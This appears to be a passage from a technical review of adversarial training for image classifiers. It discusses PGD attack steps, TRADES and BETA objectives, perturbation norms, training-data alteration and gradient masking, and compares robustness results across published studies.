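Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, found a much sharper change in robustness between two and four PGD training steps. They tested a WRN-28-10 with a multi-targeted attack, which searches separately for a perturbation towards each wrong class and succeeds if any search does. Accuracy under this attack was 0.0% after training with one or two steps, and 45.91%, 46.03% and 46.14% after training with four, eight and sixteen steps.

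To explain the jump, they measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big|.$$

After training with one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10, which is large compared with the cross-entropy loss of 2.3 from guessing uniformly among ten classes. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1. Once the loss is this close to linear, a few steps find nearly the worst perturbation, so the network learns little more from further steps. This explains why the gains in all three studies were small beyond about four steps.

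Training with a two-step attack gave no robustness in Qin's experiment but 47.75% in Gowal's. One likely reason is that Gowal and colleagues kept the weights that did best on validation images under attack, so they could have saved a network from before a collapse. The low clean accuracy of their one-step network (70.31%) suggests that they saved that network early in this way. Wang and Zhang's two-step network also stayed robust, so two steps seem to be close to the minimum needed for robustness, where the outcome may depend on the step size and the length of training.

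Qin and colleagues then added $\gamma$ to the clean training loss as a penalty, along with a second penalty on the change in loss that the gradient predicts, $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L|$. Together, the two penalties bound how much any allowed perturbation can change the loss. On ImageNet at 4/255, a network trained this way with two-step searches reached 47.0% under a strong untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. At 16/255, both networks scored about 6%, and the penalised one lost 13 points of clean accuracy.

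The right number of steps also depends on the rest of the training setup. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 networks on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255. The attacks targeted randomly chosen wrong classes. Some networks trained only on attacked images, and others on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The table gives their accuracy under a targeted PGD attack with 2,000 steps.

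| Training steps | Attacked images only | Mixed images | Mixed images, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% |

Cutting the attack from 30 steps to 5 lowers robustness by 3.3 points when the model trains only on attacked images, but removes all robustness when it trains on a mix of clean and attacked images. Xie and Yuille attribute the failure with mixed images to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over a batch. Clean and attacked images produce different statistics, and an average over both fits neither. Keeping separate statistics for the two kinds of image restored most of the robustness.

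Testing with only a few attack steps can make a network look more robust than it is. Xie and Yuille trained a network on a mix of clean and attacked images, using ten-step attacks and a penalty for giving the clean and attacked versions of an image different scores. Its accuracy was 47.3% under ten steps of PGD but only 3.3% under 2,000 steps.

Their experiment with separate statistics also gives evidence about which features the network computes, which is unusual in this literature. With the clean-image statistics, the mixed network reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly better than a network with standard training. With the attacked-image statistics, the same convolutional filters gave 64.4% on clean images and 38.3% under attack. The network is probably as vulnerable to attack as an ordinary one when it uses the clean-image statistics. If so, its filters still compute the non-robust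 features, and the normalisation layers determine how much the output relies on them.

### What the attack maximises

The usual attack raises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If each class $i$ has a linear score $w_i\cdot x$, the gradient that the attack follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,(w_i - w_y),$$

so the attack weakens the patterns of the correct class and adds a blend of patterns from all the others, weighted by their probabilities. A margin attack maximises $\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y$, where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$, and so adds only the patterns of the strongest rival. A targeted attack adds those of one chosen class. The objective can therefore change which fragile features training puts under pressure.

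TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes both the attack and the training loss. It minimises

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's vector of class probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the perturbation changes it. The attack doesn't use the correct label. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and $\beta$ sets the weight on stability.

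A rough calculation shows what this does to fragile features. Take the two-class linear model with independent features, and let $\Delta = \epsilon\|w\|_1$ be the largest shift the attack can cause in the score. For small shifts, the divergence is about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\Delta^2$, where $p$ is the typical probability of the correct class. Giving a small weight to a new feature with mean $\mu$ lowers the clean loss at a rate of $(1-p)\mu$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\beta p(1-p)\epsilon\Delta$. Training therefore uses the feature if

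$$\mu > \beta p \Delta \cdot \epsilon.$$

Ordinary adversarial training accepts a feature only if its mean $\mu$ exceeds $\epsilon$. TRADES has the same cut-off when $\beta = 5$, $p = 0.8$ and the attack can shift the score by $\Delta = 0.25$. If the attack can shift the score by only 0.1, TRADES accepts features with means as low as $0.4\epsilon$, which the attack can easily reverse. In this model, TRADES therefore limits total reliance on fragile features but does not exclude all of them.

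Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks with each combination of two training losses and three attack objectives. They tested all six with a 40-step PGD attack on the margin and with their stronger mix of attacks.

| Training loss | Attack objective | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD | Strong mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Standard adversarial | Divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |
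| Standard adversarial | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% |
| TRADES | Divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% |

TRADES in its original form beats standard adversarial training by 1.1 points, and combining it with a cross-entropy attack adds another 0.9 points. Standard training against the margin attack has the highest accuracy under 40-step PGD, but its accuracy drops by 5.9 points under the stronger tests. Gowal and colleagues take this as a sign of gradient masking. They saw a more extreme case with MART, a method that treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones. A large MART network had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the strong mix of attacks.

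The MART result is a reason to be careful with Wang and Zhang's main result. They trained a network on attacks that took a single step from a random starting point towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. This made the network about as robust as multi-step training did, apparently without label leaking. When they also perturbed the training labels, accuracy under 100-step PGD rose to 63.7%, compared with 47.2% for the network trained with seven steps. They tested only with PGD-type attacks, though they used up to 1,000 steps and both margin and cross-entropy losses.

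### Is cross-entropy the wrong target?

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object to the inner maximisation itself, in which the attack maximises cross-entropy. The error that matters is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on this error (up to a constant factor), so minimising it during training forces the error down. But maximising it does not force the error up, so an attack can find the highest possible loss and still leave the answer correct.

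In their example, an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an input with ten possible classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The network still classifies the input correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51, so the network misclassifies the input, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore selects the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

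More generally, with $K$ classes, a loss below $\log 2$ guarantees a correct answer and a loss above $\log K$ guarantees a wrong one. Between these thresholds, the answer can be either right or wrong. The thresholds are equal for two classes, and the gap between them widens as $K$ grows.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports measurements consistent with this. They attacked robust WRN-28-10 networks with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At 8/255, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack exceeded accuracy under a series of targeted attacks by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10, 5.3 on CIFAR-100 and 6.2 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The number of classes can't be the only cause, since the difference was 4.3 points on SVHN, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10.

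Robey and colleagues propose an attack called BETA, which runs a separate search for each wrong class $j$ to maximise $z_j - z_y$ and keeps the perturbation with the largest result. On CIFAR-10, this takes nine searches per image instead of one. If every search found its true maximum, BETA would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The network then trains on the perturbation BETA keeps, using ordinary cross-entropy, so the attack and the training use different objectives.

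They trained ResNet-18 networks at 8/255 and tested both the best weights, chosen on validation images, and the final ones.

| Training attack | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
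| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At their best weights, networks trained with ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD have almost equal accuracy under APGD, so BETA's better-founded objective gave no visible gain in peak robustness. Its advantage is that accuracy under attack hardly falls late in training. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using the wrong objective for the attack. The size of the effect is uncertain, because BETA's lead at the final weights is 5.6 points when measured with PGD and 1.5 with APGD. APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet it leaves the final PGD-trained network with higher accuracy than 40-step PGD does.

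BETA did very well as a test of robustness, with 30-step estimates within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, raise the same objection but propose a different fix. For a two-class problem with margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Their attack instead maximises the reflected loss $-\log(1+e^{m})$, which is a lower bound on the error. They prove that, with this change, PGD finds a near-optimal attack on a two-layer network whenever some attack fools the network by a clear margin. They also prove that adversarial training with this attack makes such a network robust, up to a small margin, if a linear classifier can separate the classes by more than the attack budget.

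With two classes, cross-entropy and the reflected loss both fall as the margin rises, so the same perturbation maximises both. The reflected loss is steep when the network is confidently correct, where cross-entropy is nearly flat. This helps an attack whose step size depends on the length of the gradient, as in Mianjy and Arora's proof, but makes no difference to a two-class attack that uses only the gradient's signs. In their experiments, reflecting the loss had no significant effect on test performance.

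### Cheaper and stronger versions of PGD

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation PGD needs without changing its result. When PGD uses a fixed step size and the signs of the gradient, it can reach only a limited set of points. With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, for example, a pixel shifted by 6 levels may move to 8, then back to 6 when the gradient changes sign. Once the whole perturbation returns to an earlier value, the same steps repeat, so continuing can't make the attack succeed. The method stores a short code for each perturbation and stops when one recurs.

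The tests covered twelve robust networks, with up to 1,000 steps per image. Stopping PGD when it entered a cycle, as well as when it succeeded, took 42% to 92% fewer steps on ImageNet and 46% to 96% fewer on CIFAR-10 than stopping only when it succeeded, and accuracy under attack was identical. On CIFAR-100, it took over 95% fewer steps for two networks and less than 2% fewer for the other two.

They suggest that stopping early could also speed up adversarial training. Stopping when the attack starts to cycle would probably save little time, because training attacks are so short. Even for the networks that cycled soonest, the attack took about 35 steps on average to repeat itself on images that resisted it, and a typical training attack stops after ten steps.

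More steps cannot make up for a poor objective. For a WRN-70-16 network on CIFAR-100, Doldo and colleagues measured 48.19% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD on cross-entropy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested what appears to be the same network, since its architecture and clean accuracy (75.22%) match. They measured 48.12% under 100 steps of APGD on cross-entropy and 42.70% under targeted attacks.

Targeted attacks are expensive because they need a new search for each class. Al-Najjar and Jelasity therefore combined two untargeted objectives. Their attack starts with cross-entropy, which gives useful gradients early on, and then switches to the difference of logits ratio:

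$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the margin. Dividing by the spread of the scores means that a network cannot weaken the attack just by multiplying all its scores by a constant. The strongest version also takes a few steps away from an unlikely class before it uses this ratio.

On a WRN-70-16 network for CIFAR-10, this version left 70.74% accuracy in 1,372 seconds, while the targeted attacks left 70.73% in 9,897 seconds. Using the ratio first and then cross-entropy was weaker, leaving 72.88%. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used the attack only to evaluate finished networks, so its value for training is unknown. Experience with margin losses suggests that an attack that works better for evaluation is not necessarily better for training.

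### Attacks that adapt to the network or the image

In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) kept the cross-entropy objective and improved the attack's search. They first made PGD's step size adaptive, starting each step large and halving it until the loss rose enough. On MNIST, training with this adaptive attack raised accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% under ordinary PGD and from 86.09% to 88.00% under the adaptive attack. Because the repeated trials make training much slower, they then replaced PGD with a 120-parameter recurrent network, trained alongside the classifier, that learns to propose the next step from the gradients so far. They report that this network consistently improved both standard adversarial training and TRADES.

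Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, weakens the attack instead. It stops the search when the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later, so that the training examples do not become too hard for the network to learn from. Such an attack may use only part of the perturbation budget. Doldo found that PGD usually needed only two or three steps to fool robust networks on the images where it succeeded at all. If each step is a quarter of the budget, three steps move each pixel by at most three quarters of the budget.

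Full PGD normally reverses fragile features, but the friendly attack, which stops at the first mistake, leaves the evidence for the two leading classes nearly balanced, which is closer to erasing the features. If the network keeps classifying an image correctly, the friendly attack runs to the end and is as strong as ordinary PGD. Other methods adjust the attack's strength for each image (LAS-AT) or each class (CFA).

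### Where the gains since 2020 came from

Changes to data and model size have improved robust accuracy more than changes to the training attack. Gowal and colleagues measured several changes separately, starting from a WRN-28-10 trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives the baseline's accuracy under the strong mix of attacks and the points each change added.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
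|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | +0.51 | +0.46 |
| TRADES | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Running average of the weights | +1.51 | +0.73 |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | +2.44 | +2.73 |

The extra images alone added 7.6 points, about fifteen times as much as six more attack steps. Enlarging a separately collected set from 200,000 images to 500,000 added 1.8 points, but enlarging it to a million lost 0.2, probably because the additional images resembled CIFAR-10 less. Combining TRADES, weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a network with 267 million parameters (the baseline has 36 million) gave 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without the extra images and 65.88% with them.

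Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in 2026, and the most robust had 70.7% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Zekai Wang and colleagues had trained it in 2023 on images from a diffusion model, which generates new pictures resembling the training set. Their WRN-28-10, which has less than a seventh as many parameters, reached 67.3%. That is about 16 points more than Gowal's baseline with the same architecture, and only 3.4 points less than the larger network.

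Stronger test attacks have not undone these gains. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reported 80.53% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network at an L2 budget of 0.5, and the same network scored 80.5% under the 2026 attacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, Doldo and colleagues measured 59.27% for a large vision transformer under 1,000-step PGD. The ResNet-152 that Qin and colleagues adversarially trained in 2019 scored 39.7% under their untargeted attack.

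Ten-step PGD remains a common training attack. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, used it for standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 to match earlier work. They changed the network rather than the attack, adding a small module that rescales activations and is meant to reduce the influence of non-robust features. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28%.

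The same module appeared to add 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, more than three times as much. Much of that apparent gain must come from the module making PGD less effective. The other evidence about features is a set of heat maps that show the modified network attending more to the object and less to the background. Fragile patterns can lie on the object too, so the maps don't show whether the network has stopped relying on them.

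## How do the size and norm of the perturbation decide which features are suppressed?

Adversarial training suppresses only the features that its allowed perturbations can make misleading. Ilyas and colleagues define robustness relative to a chosen set of perturbations, so a feature can be robust to one set and non-robust to another. Training would not suppress a feature beyond the reach of the allowed perturbations, even if the attack always found the worst one. The maximum perturbation size sets how strong a feature must be to survive training, and the norm determines which kinds of feature the attack can shift most.

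### Concentrated and spread-out features

How far an attacker can shift a feature depends heavily on the norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers in an image, so an attacker can use a whole L1 budget on a few pixels. Common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. Suppose a linear feature is the sum of some of an image's 3,072 numbers. The table shows the most that each attacker can shift this feature.

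| Numbers in the sum | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L-infinity, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 12 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 22.4 | 62.7 |

If the sum of 20 numbers has a mean of $5y$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label, only the L1 attacker can reverse the sign of that mean. If the sum of 2,000 numbers has a mean of $20y$, only the L2 and L-infinity attackers can. Training against L-infinity attacks therefore most strongly penalizes reliance on faint patterns spread over the whole image, while training against L1 attacks does so for patterns in a few pixels.

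### Sensitivity that falls gradually

Increasing the perturbation budget may remove a feature gradually. Ilyas and colleagues show this with two normally distributed classes, $x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_*, \Sigma_*)$. The learner estimates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, and predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a large weight to any direction in which the data vary little, even if the class means are close together along it. Such a direction is useful but fragile, because a change with a small L2 norm is large compared with the natural spread of the data along it.

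In the robust version, an attacker with an L2 budget changes each input so as to make it as unlikely as possible under the learned distribution. The learner still finds the true mean, but the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma_* + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_* + \tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which has the same variance in every direction, and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With no attacker, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula gives the true covariance. A larger budget blends more of the identity into the learned covariance, so the learned variance in the fragile directions is higher than the true variance.

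Suppose one direction has a mean of $y$ and a variance of 1, and a second, independent direction has a mean of $0.1y$ and a variance of 0.01. The two are equally useful, since each mean is one standard deviation from zero. The weight on each direction is its mean divided by its learned variance.

| L2 budget | Weight on the first direction | Weight on the fragile direction | Fragile weight relative to the first |
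|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.06 | 0.98 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

At a budget of 0.29, almost three times the mean of the fragile direction, that direction's weight has fallen by 93% but is not zero. If the formula held for every budget, the relative weight would approach 0.1, the ratio of the two means.

In the linear model with a classification loss, by contrast, a feature's weight is exactly zero once the budget reaches the feature's mean. The results differ because the attackers maximise different quantities. In the Gaussian model, the attacker pushes each input further from the mean of its own class, in whatever direction the input already deviates, rather than towards the decision boundary. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about the budget at which a trained classifier would drop a feature. Ilyas and colleagues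 also prove the theorem only for budgets below some threshold, and for a slightly relaxed attacker whose perturbations are limited in their average squared length.

They conclude that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the shape of the data and the attacker's norm, because for a fixed total variance, the attack raises the loss least when the data vary equally in all directions. They suggest viewing adversarial training as a prior, or built-in preference, for features that fit that norm, so changing the norm changes the preference.

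### Training data that strengthens weak features

The budget a trainer needs also depends on the training data. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when someone slightly alters every training image before training begins, leaving the labels correct and the test images unchanged. Its theory uses a version of the linear data model with one strong feature of mean $y$ and many weak features of mean $\eta y$, all with the same standard deviation.

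Let $\eta = 0.1$, and suppose both the alteration and the later test attack can change each feature by $\epsilon = 0.2$. On the original data, adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 drops the weak features, because the training attack can reverse the sign of a mean of 0.1. The same happens if the alteration pushes the features towards the wrong label, because their means become $-0.1y$ and the training attack can still reverse their sign.

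The outcome changes if the alteration pushes every feature towards the correct label. Tao and colleagues call this a hypocritical perturbation because it makes the data look easier to classify. The weak means rise to $0.3y$, and a training attack of 0.2 brings them back to $0.1y$. Training is then equivalent to standard training on the original data, so the model learns the non-robust classifier. Tao and colleagues prove that this is the optimal linear classifier in this case.

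With 300 weak features and a standard deviation of 1/3, the classifier is almost 100% accurate under the exact worst-case attack on its altered training data, but less than 0.1% accurate under an attack of the same size on unaltered test data. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 99.2% accurate under that test attack. The inner maximisation is not at fault, because the training attack was exact. The model keeps every non-robust feature because those features were robust in the altered training data.

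To remove the weak features, the training attack must cancel both the alteration and the original mean, which takes a budget of $\epsilon + \eta = 0.3$. Tao and colleagues prove that the optimal classifier still uses all the weak features under any smaller budget.

For data in general, they prove that a budget of $2\epsilon$ is always enough. If the alteration added $p$ to an image $x$, with $\|p\| \le \epsilon$, then

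$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 2\epsilon} L(x+p+\delta,\, y) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

because the attacker can spend up to $\epsilon$ on undoing $p$ and still have $\epsilon$ left for an ordinary attack. A model with a low loss under the larger attack on the altered images must therefore have a low loss under the smaller attack on the original ones. The bound promises little, however, if the model cannot reach a low loss at $2\epsilon$ in the first place.

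### The same manipulation on real images

Tao and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 8/255, choosing each change to lower another network's loss, whereas an attack would raise it. They had briefly trained that network adversarially at 2/255, which worked better than using a standard network. They then trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and tested it at 8/255 on ordinary test images.

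| Training images | Training budget | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/255 | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| Altered | 8/255 | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |
| Altered | 14/255 | 80.00% | 52.92% | 48.63% |

The alteration lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.6 points and raised clean accuracy by 5.9, as we would expect if the network relied more on fragile but predictive features. Clean accuracy also rose on three other datasets, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.50% to 35.43% on SVHN, from 24.30% to 18.74% on CIFAR-100, and from 18.54% to 12.53% on Tiny-ImageNet. Four earlier kinds of alteration, designed by other researchers to ruin standard training, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by at most about two points.

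The network keeps far more robustness than the linear theory predicts, probably because real images contain features of many strengths and the alteration makes only some of them stronger than the perturbation budget. The alteration also has to be applied to most of the training set to have much effect. When 60% of the images were left unaltered, accuracy under PGD was 49.20%, close to the 50.63% without any alteration.

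Raising the training budget restored the lost robustness. The best budget was 14/255 for standard adversarial training and MART, and 12/255 for TRADES, so Tao and colleagues recommend a training budget of 1.5 to 1.75 times the size of the alteration. This is less than the guaranteed factor of 2, which fits the linear result that the extra budget only has to match the natural strength of the weak features.

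The experiment is an artificial example of a general limit. Any fragile pattern that is stronger than the budget in the training images will survive training, as the strongest planted patterns did in the experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. If the same pattern is weaker in later images, an attack within the original budget can reverse it.

### Training in one norm and testing in another

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) compared three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture (WRN-28-10), each trained against attacks in a different norm. They tested the networks on six kinds of attack that none had been trained on. The L0 attack changes a few pixels by any amount, and others add adversarially chosen snow or JPEG compression errors. The last column counts an image only if the network withstands all six attacks.

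| Norm in training | L0 | Snow | JPEG | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 79.0% | 22.9% | 48.4% | 12.8% |
| L2 | 67.5% | 26.1% | 45.4% | 16.2% |
| L-infinity | 55.5% | 32.9% | 33.4% | 19.1% |

The L1 network withstands the L0 attack best and the L-infinity network worst, which matches the calculation for concentrated features. The order is reversed on snow. The three networks have almost the same average score over the six attacks (46.2% to 47.5%), so no norm gave a general advantage. Each network seems to have kept features that another kind of attack can exploit.

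*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a leaderboard of robust models, under attacks in several norms. Their average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy under L-infinity attacks, and their accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks were consistently least accurate under L1 attacks.

Adversarial training can use attacks in several norms at once and train on whichever perturbation gives the highest loss. The usual measure is then union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all of the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, trains on the worse of two attacks and keeps the network's predictions under both similar. With the common CIFAR-10 budgets, a ResNet-18 trained this way from scratch reached 44.6% union accuracy. *S2O* (2026) reports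 even higher union accuracy at two other sets of budgets, with an added penalty based on weight statistics.

RAMP pairs L1 with L-infinity at the common budgets because their allowed regions have the largest volumes and their convex hull contains most of the L2 region. The calculation for linear features also supports this pairing, because the L2 attack is never the strongest. The L1 attack is strongest against a feature that sums fewer than about 380 numbers, and the L-infinity attack is strongest against one that sums more.

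If the L2 budget rises from 0.5 to 1.5, however, the L2 attack shifts sums of roughly 60 to 2,300 input values more than the L1 or L-infinity attack does. Training on only L1 and L-infinity attacks should then leave the model using many features that depend on an intermediate number of inputs. E-AT, an earlier method that samples only those two attacks, had 25.5% accuracy under L2 attacks at this budget, compared with 37.2% for RAMP.

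Training a network against one norm can also reduce its robustness to another. Jiang and Singh found that a network trained against L-infinity attacks lost much of its L-infinity robustness after a single epoch of training on L1 attacks. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to avoid this conflict by giving a network several versions of some layers, called experts, and a router that picks one for each input. They take the experts from a curve in weight space between an L1-trained network and an L-infinity-trained one. Networks near each end of the curve are most robust to the norm used to train that end, while L2 robustness peaks in between.

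Zhang and Wang's method reached 18.23% union accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, about two points above the best alternative they tested. These figures come from AutoAttack and may be too high. Zhang and Wang also designed an L-infinity attack that steers inputs to the expert specialised in L1. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.58% under this attack, compared with 19.71% under the standard L-infinity attack. If 14.58% is the accuracy of the whole model, its union accuracy on CIFAR-100 cannot be higher than that.

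### Rotations and shifts

Turning an image by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than any of these budgets allow, although a person sees the same object. In *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, Wang and Horne (2020) tested whether features that withstand pixel attacks also withstand rotations and shifts. They trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on either CIFAR-10 or the robustified version that Ilyas and colleagues had built with an L2-trained network, so they did not test adversarially trained networks directly. They then attacked each network by trying a grid of rotations and shifts and keeping any that fooled it.

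| Attack | Original training images | Robustified training images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 84.75% |
| Rotation up to 10° | 80.97% | 67.78% |
| Rotation up to 30° | 36.77% | 24.94% |
| Rotation up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels | 15.28% | 9.88% |

Training on the robustified images made the network less robust to all of these movements. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. Under rotations of up to 30°, it kept 29% of its clean accuracy, while the network trained without these images kept 39%. Training with larger random rotations helped both networks but did not close the gap, and neither did architectures designed to handle rotation.

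Robustness did carry over partly between pixel norms. Networks trained on the robustified images withstood weak L-infinity attacks but not attacks of 8/255.

Wang and Horne speculate that there are no "spatially robust features". A more modest explanation is that L2 training did not favour features that survive rotation, so the rebuilt images did not favour them either. The definition of a robust feature covers both rotations and pixel changes, but a feature can be robust to one and not the other.

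### What a larger budget costs

A larger budget or an additional norm lets training suppress more features, including some that help on clean images. Jiang and Singh's results for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP show how quickly clean accuracy can fall as a result.

| L1, L2 and L-infinity budgets | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 86.3% | 59.1% |
| 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 82.1% | 44.0% |
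| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 74.4% | 37.1% |

Union accuracy falls from the top of the table to the bottom partly because the test attacks grow along with the training attacks. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the test attacks, yet it also drops by almost 12 points. At the largest budgets, E-AT kept 83.5% clean accuracy, nine points more than RAMP, by leaving L2 attacks out of training, which also led to the low L2 robustness described above.

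Clean accuracy also falls when training uses a larger budget in a single norm. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues doubled the L-infinity budget in PGD training to 16/255, clean accuracy fell by about 13 points. On the altered images of Tao and colleagues, raising the budget from 8/255 to 14/255 lowered it by eight points, though part of the clean accuracy at 8/255 came from the features that the alteration had strengthened.

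Adversarial training does not, in principle, have to reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a pair of distributions that many classifiers separate perfectly. Standard training picks a fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. On real images, a trainer has to search for a workable perturbation size, and each attempt requires a full run of adversarial training. Tao and colleagues say that large perturbations may require many more training examples. A large enough perturbation can also change what the image shows, and training then penalises the network for giving the right answer.

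## What can accuracy under attack reveal about the features a model uses?

Low accuracy under attack shows that a model depends on something fragile, but high accuracy does not show that it has stopped using non-robust features. To conclude that it has, we would have to infer from the failure of one attack that no allowed perturbation would succeed, and then infer from this robustness that the model doesn't use non-robust features. Better attacks and mathematical proofs can support the first inference. The second fails even in a linear model with two features, where the robustness is certain.

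### Gradient masking

PGD finds a harmful perturbation only if the gradient leads towards one. When gradients are masked, they don't, so attacks fail even though harmful perturbations exist. Networks can learn to mask gradients during training, as the collapsed FGSM-trained networks did. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences that mask gradients by design. Some include a step with no usable derivative. Some add randomness, so each gradient describes only one random draw. Others use such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

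Athalye and colleagues found ways around all three. If a step has no derivative, the attacker runs the network unchanged but uses a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If a long chain of computations spoils the gradient, the attacker searches over a different set of variables in which the gradient behaves well. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was not among the seven, and its CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack.

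Gradient masking often leaves signs, which are departures from how attacks should behave when gradients are useful. A multi-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. Random sampling should not find harmful perturbations that a gradient search misses. A larger budget should make attacks more successful, and an unlimited one should let them succeed every time. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a defence can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients.

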